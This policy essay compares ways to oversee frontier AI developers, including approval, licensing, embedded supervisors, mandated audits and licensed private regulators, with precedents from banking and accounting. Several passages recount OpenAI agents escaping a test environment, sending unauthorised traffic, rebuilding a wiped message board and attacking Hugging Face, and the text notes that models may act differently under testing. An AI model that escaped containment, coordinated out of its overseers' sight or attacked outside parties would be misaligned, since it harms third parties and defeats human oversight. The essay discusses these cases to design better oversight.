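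A second difficulty is that AI models, unlike a pill's formula, change after approval. Developers keep adjusting them and customers connect them to new tools, so new abilities can appear long after the agency's tests. If every change needed fresh approval, developers would delay repairs as well as improvements. American regulation of medical devices offers a possible compromise. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it will make to a device and how it will test them, and changes within that plan need no new application. This works for changes the developer can foresee, but not for new uses that customers discover.

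Recall is the other way to respond to changes after release, and Salvador cites the FAA's grounding of one type of 737 MAX in 2024 as an example. A developer can withdraw a model in minutes if it runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can retrieve every copy once the weights are published. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) report in *Frontier AI Regulation* that Meta gave researchers controlled access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

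The attack on Hugging Face exposes the most serious gap, because OpenAI's agents did the damage before any release decision. An approval agency would probably have wanted the test that went wrong, since it needs to know what a model can do with its safeguards off. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, whereas the people most at risk in a drug trial have agreed to take part.

Advocates of approval have a good precedent for regulating models before release. American companies must send the FDA their plan and wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. Salvador's permission to train serves a similar purpose, and an AI regulator could require separate permission for dangerous tests. The regulator would still have to know that the training or test was taking place. A drug company can't sell a new drug without human trials, but a developer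 can profit from an unapproved model by using it to write the company's software.

### Licensing the developer

Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the options for enforcement early in the debate. These ranged from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority that could publicise breaches, impose fines and, in the worst cases, deny a company access to the market. Such an authority would act after a breach, so they also considered preventing breaches by requiring a government licence to release a frontier model and possibly another to develop one.

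Their reasons for licensing development as well as release were that thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and paid testers use it before the public does, and some developers may never intend to sell it. They also cited two precedents. American law requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs must register, control access and accept inspections.

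Anderljung and colleagues thought licences might be excessive for the models of 2023, and wanted standards, reliable tests and expert officials in place before licensing began. Three years later, American states have adopted the reporting duties and fines from the paper's list, but none has adopted a licence that depends on a developer's safety.

The industry's support for licensing has weakened. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that he favoured licensing requirements for the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Some outsiders still want licences. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for public licensing before Anthropic or OpenAI sells shares to the public.

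In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) describes how licences could work at each stage. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for the data centre in which OpenAI trains a model. OpenAI would need one licence to train the model there and another to release it. To get and keep these licences, OpenAI would have to show that it protected the weights from thieves and disloyal staff, tested the model at regular intervals during training, and watched for dangerous use afterwards. The licensing body could be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

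Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to create a licensing system for frontier AI. LawAI, a think tank, reached this conclusion in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, although it found that parts of such a system could rest on existing powers over defence production and exports.

A licence makes disclosure a condition of staying in business, so the agency can insist on answers even when no new product is awaiting approval. But a company can meet every condition of its licence and still train a dangerous model. Smith's separate licence for release would help, but the agency would again need a good enough test.

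Licensing also depends on the threat of revocation, which officials may be unwilling to carry out. Suppose they believe a developer's carelessness creates a 2% chance of $500 billion in damage over the next year, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If closing the company would cost its customers, lenders and the government $50 billion, officials would probably leave its licence in place. The company could predict this, so the threat would not change its behaviour.

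Suppliers as well as users can depend on a developer in this way. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to the Common Dreams article. If officials closed a company with such commitments, they would also hurt those who built and financed its data centres.

The accounting industry shows what can happen when few firms remain. In 2002 a federal prosecution put Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, out of business. Three years later KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction if KPMG paid $456 million and accepted outside monitoring. A conviction might have left large companies with only three big firms to choose from.

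The Pentagon banned Anthropic, a leading developer, in February 2026, and in June the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Anthropic attributed the June suspension to export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). These cases suggest that the government can credibly threaten a short suspension, at least while other developers can supply similar models, but they are weak evidence that it would shut a developer down permanently.

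In October Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would restrict the government's power to suspend AI models. CNA reports that only a federal judge could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and only at the Commerce Department's request and because of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is close to the opposite of drug approval, because the model stays in use unless officials prove it is dangerous. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill, which provides for emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

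Supporters of licensing can address the problem of dependence by making the sanction narrower. Smith's separate licences would let officials stop a developer's next training run while hospitals and banks kept using its existing models. If stopping the run cost $3 billion in the example above, preventing an expected loss of $10 billion would justify it, so the developer would have good reason to believe that officials would act. This works only when the danger comes from the next model, because stopping a training run does not remove models already in use.

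### Supervisors inside the company

Banking supervisors monitor banks continuously rather than waiting for an application. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. These teams read daily and weekly reports, meet managers, and ask how the bank reached particular decisions. Some American examiners have permanent desks inside the banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

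In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a similar system for AI. A law would forbid developers to train models above a compute threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on tests and safety measures, and could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

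Wills argues that supervision suits a technology whose dangers are still uncertain, because the government can learn a great deal without imposing rigid rules too early. Supervision also allows for the debate that Bovens places between disclosure and judgement, which the American state laws largely omit. A supervisor who reads a vague summary of internal risks can ask the company's staff in person what it means, and can examine models that the company never sells.

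According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by the UN's scientific panel, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. A supervisor could have asked about the traffic in May, whereas the states learned of it from published accounts. But OpenAI's engineers had full access and missed its importance, so a supervisor might have missed it too.

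Wills admits that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily and that companies may not know how to comply. Supervisors who hold a developer's secrets become targets for hackers. They may also grow too deferential to the industry, or so zealous that they delay useful products. He thinks careful design and good recruitment can limit these problems. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he observes that supervisors often use real power effectively even though their own accountability is sometimes limited.

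### From embedded evaluators to a supervisor who can halt

In September 2026 two developers voluntarily promised part of this system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

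Giving evaluators employee-level access could reveal more than any disclosure law now in force. But the companies decide what that access includes, and an evaluator who sees something alarming can't stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that evaluators under Anthropic's plan would only be auditors working on site, because the plan leaves out three features of bank supervision. The bank does not employ its supervisors and cannot stop their pay, supervisors can escalate a concern through steps known in advance, and they can ultimately order the bank to act.

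An alternative proposed in October would give each developer an independent team. The team's leader could forbid the developer to start a training run above a stated size, release a model above a stated level of ability, or let agents operate outside their test environment. The leader would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The team would take any concern first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. All participating developers would pay into a common fund run by that body.

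Rosenbacke and colleagues would build this up in stages:

1. **Publication.** A developer publishes who can stop a model and who can override that person. It also publishes how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. One company can do this without waiting for the others.
2. **Contract.** Developers give the outside supervisor the power to halt. Because a company that agreed to this alone could fall behind its rivals, these clauses take effect only once a set number of developers have signed.
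3. **Law.** A statute adds licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions, so that companies that never signed have to comply as well.

American banking has been cited as a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house to settle payments with one another. It examined members when rumours spread about them, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed, and statutory supervision came later.

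The clearing house had more power over banks than a club of AI developers would have over its members, because banks needed it to do business with one another. Developers don't need each other in this way, so expulsion would harm them much less. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could put pressure on developers instead, by refusing to deal with unsupervised companies. They acknowledge that even a signed contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer could withdraw rather than give up a model that took years of work, so they eventually want a law. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

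A power to halt would have helped only at certain moments in 2026. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents out, so no supervisor could have refused permission. But OpenAI did decide to restart its evaluations after wiping a message board that the agents had built, and within days the agents had built another. A supervisor who knew about the first board could have blocked the restart until OpenAI understood what had happened.

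### When examiners saw the problem and did not stop it

Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and Signature Bank all failed in the spring of 2023, even though all three had supervisors. Tarullo (2026) notes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that these were three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal size.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a critical review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. In November 2021 its supervisors had sent the bank six formal findings about how it would cope if depositors withdrew their money, yet they still rated the bank satisfactory in this area. They noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in three successive annual examinations, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. By March 2023 the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors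 were still preparing a stronger measure when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

The review blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first. It also found that changes in Federal Reserve policy had made supervision less assertive, and staff described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion. Doubt therefore delayed the supervisors, whereas in drug approval it delays the company.

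Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 is still the largest American bank failure. A Senate investigation found that the bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies in five years but did little to make the bank correct them. The bank's fees supplied up to 15% of the agency's revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose their common fund to prevent this kind of dependence. But with only a few developers contributing, each one's share could be larger than Washington Mutual's. Compulsory payments would reduce the danger, because a developer could not threaten to stop paying.

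Credit Suisse's supervisor, FINMA, could withdraw the bank's licence but could not fine it. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 matters that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. After the bank collapsed, FINMA asked for the power to impose fines and for rules that would make named managers responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must use its powers as well as have them. They want supervisors to record each decision not to act, and someone else to review it. These records would show when a supervisor had hesitated, though the reviewer could be just as hesitant.

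These failures give a one-sided picture, because no inquiry follows when supervisors quietly fix a bank's problems. "The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance" (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, offers better evidence of supervision's average effect. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts and gives extra attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that is among the largest in its district may get more scrutiny than an equally large bank in a district with bigger banks. The researchers found that the more closely watched banks had less risky loans and less volatile earnings, but grew no more slowly and were no less profitable. Supervision thus seems to reduce ordinary risk, but a regulator of frontier AI is most concerned with rare disasters.

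In 1991, after hundreds of American savings banks had failed, Congress tried to limit supervisors' hesitation by requiring them to take specified steps as a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, fell below fixed levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital stayed above those levels until it collapsed. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of danger comparable to capital, so a similar rule for developers would have to rely on events. For example, it could require the supervisor to halt an evaluation whenever an agent left its test environment, and to keep it halted until someone outside the company had reviewed the cause.

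## Models in which firms, auditors or private regulators do part of the work

An approval agency or a team of resident supervisors needs officials who understand frontier models nearly as well as the developers do, and governments employ few such people. Some reformers would therefore have more of the work done outside government. The developer could write its own safety rules for officials to enforce, an independent auditor could check the developer, or the state could license private regulators and let developers choose among them. Each arrangement needs fewer expert officials, but only the state can fine or close a company that has not agreed to oversight.

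### Rules the developer writes for itself

A legislature can require a company to study its own risks, write a plan for managing them and follow it, without specifying which precautions to take. In "Management-Based Regulation" (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that this approach is most useful where companies differ too much for one rule to suit them and officials can't easily measure the result. Frontier AI meets at least the second condition, because nobody can measure how close a developer has come to causing a catastrophe.

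California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts have developers publish their own safety frameworks and assess their own models. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its framework.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum of how much detail a legislature can leave to developers. It runs from principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure, to rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular test protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve its purpose. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators'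 expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time.

American states have followed only part of this advice. SB 53 leaves the details to developers without close official oversight. It also gives courts no principle for judging a framework, so they can decide whether a developer followed its own approach but not whether that approach was good. New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, since repealed, would have supplied such a principle.

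The advice also assumes, as Schuett and colleagues state, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since criticising a test is usually easier than designing one. But in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a regulator assessing OpenAI's substitute tests would still have needed to know whether they measured the model's autonomy.

Some evidence suggests that regulating management can work. During the 1990s several American states required factories to write plans for using and releasing fewer toxic chemicals, but usually did not require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear found in "Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?" (2007) that factories in these states reduced their reported releases more than factories elsewhere, at least for the first six years. Managers may have found savings they had overlooked when they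 wrote the plans, but a frontier developer is less likely to save money by delaying a model.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 uses a model's training compute to decide which developers to cover. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) gives several reasons to regulate the company as a whole. A fixed compute threshold that covers only the leading developers today will cover much smaller firms later. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a single model is a poor unit to regulate. Many older thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the initial run. Rules for the company could cover its research practices, its internal processes and everything it builds, including models it never sells.

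Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan developed this argument in "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" (2025). They suggested that a law could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

Suppose a company with no sales spends $3 billion a year and trains five separate models with 8 × 10^25 operations each. The spending test would cover it from the start. SB 53 would not apply, because none of the models crosses the act's threshold of 10^26 operations, although together they used 4 × 10^26. Even if one model did cross the threshold, the company would escape the act's fines because it has no revenue.

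A $1 billion spending test could also miss a company that built a dangerous model for less by copying its rivals' methods, and it could cover a carmaker that spent more on driving software that poses no catastrophic risk. The test determines only whom to regulate, so a legislature could use it with any system, from published frameworks to resident supervision.

### How a company can weaken its own rules

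A company that writes the standard by which officials will judge it can set a low one. It can also lower the standard later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development, or include an exception in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to acknowledge the change publicly. A developer that used such an exception would be following its framework, so California would have no breach to penalise.

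After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain adopted new regulations for offshore oil in 1992. An operator must write a "safety case", a document that identifies the dangers on its platform and explains why its precautions are adequate. The operator may not run the platform until the Health and Safety Executive, a public body, accepts the document. The Executive must also accept any material revision.

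The British operator still writes the plan, but it can't put a weak one into effect or quietly weaken a good one. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework first and justify the change afterwards. If frameworks required approval from California's Office of Emergency Services, the office could reject one with vague thresholds or a broad exception for competition, but it would need staff who could tell a good framework from a bad one.

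### Compulsory audits in Illinois

A state without such staff can require the developer to hire an independent auditor that has them. The Illinois General Assembly's act requires each large developer to commission an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and related disclosures. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report.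 Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

This gives the state a second opinion on claims that California has to take largely on trust. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so a company with vague promises can pass easily. The auditor has to consider incident reporting, which the act covers in a separate section, only as far as the developer's framework includes it. Officials can request the audit report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

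The Illinois Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have an audit, or use an auditor's findings in a suit over a developer's failure to follow its framework. The act sets no penalty for careless or dishonest auditors. The only qualifications it requires of them are demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) criticize the statute for describing a profession that does not exist.

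### California's registry of auditors

California's legislature has repeatedly considered compulsory AI audits and dropped them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on private verifiers, lists versions of SB 53 and several other bills that once required independent audits. None of these requirements had become law by July 2026. In a letter opposing another bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups said that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". They wanted recognised standards and professional credentials for auditors, and legal consequences for misconduct. This objection suits companies that would prefer not to be audited, but the Illinois act does lack these safeguards.

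California has chosen to start by regulating AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General.

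A registered auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial or business relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company within 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to avoid offending it.

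Unlike Illinois, California does not require frontier developers to hire anyone on its registry. Illinois developers must arrange their first audits a year before California's registry has to open.

### Proposals for stricter audits

Two proposals published in June 2026 would have auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, as well as whether it follows its own rules. The committee describes a federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, under which large developers would use a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would assess whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, receive their results and refer suspected violations to the US Attorney General. It could also suspend a verifier or revoke its licence.

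Anthropic's proposal would require developers to work with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, question the developer and test its most capable models. It would then publish its own review, stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. Under the Illinois act, by contrast, the developer publishes the audit report after making its own redactions.

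Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in "Frontier AI Auditing" (2026). The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification designed to catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. This distinction is useful because an ordinary audit depends heavily on the company's records. An auditor who spends three weeks reading documents may find that a safety test never took place, but will probably not find an incident that nobody wrote down.

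### What changed in financial auditing in 2002

American law has required large listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, but until 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised itself, with big firms reviewing one another's work. Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. At about the same time, Deloitte & Touche gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a favourable review. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services in 2000.

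Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Auditors of listed companies must register with the Board, which inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. It can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, rather than the executives who prepare the accounts.

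| | Financial audit before 2002 | Financial audit after 2002 | Illinois AI audit from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the auditor | Other accounting firms | A public board with inspectors | Nobody under the act |
| Penalty for bad auditing | Lawsuits, and action by the securities regulator or the states | These, plus fines and bans by the board | None in the act |
| Who hires the auditor | Usually the company's executives | Independent directors | The developer |
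| Other paid work for the same client | Widely allowed | Mostly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |

The change appears to have improved auditing, although its effect is hard to separate from everything else that followed the scandals. Phillip Lamoreaux's "Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?" (2016) offers a good comparison, because some foreign governments refused to let the Board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the Board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to report serious weaknesses in a client's controls, or doubts about whether the client would survive.

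Public inspection has not made audits reliable. The Board found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, although the figure for all audits is probably lower because it chooses many audits that look risky. Financial auditors have accounting standards that took decades to develop, whereas AI auditors do not yet have agreed ways to measure most of the risks they would assess.

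### When the audited company pays the auditor

Even after 2002, listed companies pay their own auditors. The Illinois act also lets developers pay theirs, provided that neither party has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the result. An auditor can meet both conditions and still want the developer to hire it again. Suppose it expects to earn $30 million from the developer over the next few years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that business by 20 percentage points. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor $6 million on average, while the Illinois act sets no fine for leniency.

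The risk of losing its reputation did not keep Arthur Andersen honest as Enron's auditor, even though Enron's fees made up less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. An AI auditor with only five or six potential clients could depend far more on each of them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large this problem can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories, as they describe in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings.

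Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for smoke and dust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they checked reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. The factories' response probably also depended on the state regulator, which could cut off a serious polluter's water and electricity.

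A legislature could copy most of this for frontier AI by having developers pay into a common fund and letting a public body choose the auditors. Anthropic's proposal includes pooled or government funding. Auditors also need expensive computing power. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but a developer that disliked an investigation could decline to provide free access for the next one.

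### Private regulators with a public licence

Auditors check compliance with a standard somebody else wrote. In "Regulatory Markets" (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed letting private bodies write the detailed standards too. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later.

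For example, the government might set a maximum rate at which testers could get a model to give useful help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might require certain filters, while another might use its own AI system to monitor the model's traffic. If the second method were cheaper and worked as well, the regulator that invented it would win customers. Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would produce better regulatory methods than a government agency could develop by itself.

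Ball cites their paper as one of his main inspirations, but his scheme would be voluntary for developers. A government commission would license private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry. A developer that joined one would accept its safety and security standards and a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages. The private body could withdraw this protection if the developer broke its standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored such breaches.

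A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball argues, for example, that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escapes from a test and defrauds people on the internet. More than a year after he wrote this, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI under his scheme, because the harm came from OpenAI's own use of its models.

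### What legal protection is worth

A developer will join only if it expects the protection to save it more than membership would cost. Suppose it expects to pay $80 million a year in damages for misuse of its models, and meeting a private regulator's standards would cost $30 million a year. Full protection would leave it $50 million better off. Ball also considers a narrower version that would protect developers only from claims below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. If disasters above that limit accounted for $60 million of the expected damages, this version would save the developer only $20 million, which is less than the cost of meeting the standards, so it would not join.

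The limit is attractive for the public because it keeps developers liable for the disasters that matter most. But it also gives developers much less reason to join, unless the legislature makes them more clearly liable in the first place. American courts have not settled how far a developer is responsible for what its customers do, and a company that expects to win such cases would gain little from protection against them.

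Rewarding certified developers with protection from lawsuits over misuse can leave victims without compensation. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find, but not the developer. Ball argues that telephone and electricity companies already have similar protection, since nobody can expect them to pay for every crime committed with a telephone or a computer. The comparison supports some limit on liability, but an AI developer can often train its model to refuse a fraudster's request, which a telephone company can't do with its network. Protecting developers is more reasonable if the private regulator makes them take such precautions, so potential victims have a stake in how strict the regulator is, even though they had no part in choosing it.

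### Why competing regulators may become lenient

A private regulator can attract developers by finding cheaper ways to make them safe or by requiring less of them, which developers might find just as attractive. Suppose a strict regulator's standards cost a developer $30 million a year, a lenient one's cost $5 million, and both give the same legal protection. The developer saves $25 million a year by choosing the lenient regulator, which grows by taking business from the strict one.

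This has happened in other markets. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. "Customer-Driven Misconduct" (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, examined 28 million tests and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Similarly, borrowers usually pay the credit rating agencies that judge how likely they are to repay their debts. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch, a third large agency, gained business, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well.

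Ball expects this problem and would address it through the commission's power to revoke licences. If a private regulator lost its licence, all its clients would lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a regulator known for leniency. In the example above, where the protection is worth $80 million, the expected loss would exceed the $25 million saved if the chance of revocation were above about 31%.

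The commission would struggle to make revocation that likely. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, which suggests it would be rare. If most large developers had chosen the same lenient regulator, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and officials would hesitate for much the same reasons they hesitate to close a large bank. The commission would also need smaller sanctions, such as fining the private regulator, forbidding it to accept new clients or moving its existing clients elsewhere.

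Without a power of revocation, the state could not take back the ability it had given private bodies to cancel other people's right to sue. Revocation also depends on disclosure. The commission would need to see the private regulator's files and independently check some of that regulator's clients. Otherwise, it would learn that the standards were lenient only after an accident.

### What became of SB 813

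California came close to trying this model. The early version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private regulators for renewable three-year terms, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These regulators would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption was weaker than Ball's protection, but it would still have rewarded developers for getting their models certified.

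The legislature removed both the certificates and the presumption. Governor Newsom signed the act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. Developers do not have to use these organizations, which may charge the companies they assess market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

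A developer that does use a verifier gets little legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can cite a good audit in its defence, but the injured person can also use any warning that the developer ignored. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning an audit. Customers or insurers may still come to demand one, and the agency's criteria would then help them identify competent verifiers.

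Fathom, which sponsored the bill, was one of Ball's employers when he published his framework. The final act keeps his idea of having a public body designate private experts but omits the incentive his scheme depends on. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would have made that incentive unnecessary by requiring companies to choose a regulator, but the act does not require this either.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's designation because of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor security or other failings. These sanctions affect the verifier's business, but its clients have no protection to lose. Developers therefore have less reason to avoid a lenient verifier than they would under Ball's plan.

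| Law or proposal | Who checks the developer | Public sanctions on the developer | Public sanctions on the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody, unless the developer arranges it | A lawsuit for breaking its framework or reporting duties | None |
| Illinois audits | An auditor it must hire | The same, and for a missing audit | None in the act |
| California auditor registry | A registered auditor, if it hires one | None added | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
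| California SB 813 | A designated verifier, if it hires one | None added | Suspension or loss of designation |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | A licensed verifier it must hire | Enforcement by the US Attorney General | Suspension or loss of licence |
| Ball's framework | A licensed private regulator, if it joins one | Damages in court if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Loss of licence, which also ends its clients' protection |

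Illinois and California have each enacted half of an audit system. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but has no special power to discipline a bad one. California can expel bad auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Either state could add the missing half by amending its act, without waiting for Congress.

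## Obstacles that every model meets

Even if Illinois gained the power to discipline careless auditors, those auditors would still have to work out what a frontier model can do, and the model might behave differently while they tested it. A licensing agency or a resident supervisor would have the same problem. Redesigning the institution also wouldn't make experts cheap to hire or stop a company from moving abroad.

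### The knowledge gap

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, and frontier AI developers don't fully understand their own models either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing oversight arrangements to examine how far disclosure can help. Rost asked six questions about each arrangement, covering its legitimacy, accountability, power to correct or halt a system, protection against arbitrary power, level of government, and resilience. He rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing, for a total of 36 ratings.

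Rost assessed accountability using Bovens's three stages of information, debate and judgement, and looked for an independent forum that had actually enforced something. One of the six arrangements is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He included it because reformers often propose it as a model for AI.

| Arrangement | Accountability | Rost's main reasons |
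|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Trade secrets hide the method, and nobody systematically investigates errors |
| FDA regulation of medical devices that use AI | Strong | Public summaries, expert committees and a power of recall |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Heavy reliance on self-assessment; few national authorities in place by early 2025 |
| IAEA inspections | Strong | Inspectors measure physical quantities, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions |
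| UK AI Security Institute | Adequate | Published reports and scrutiny by Parliament |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | No outside verification, forum or consequences |

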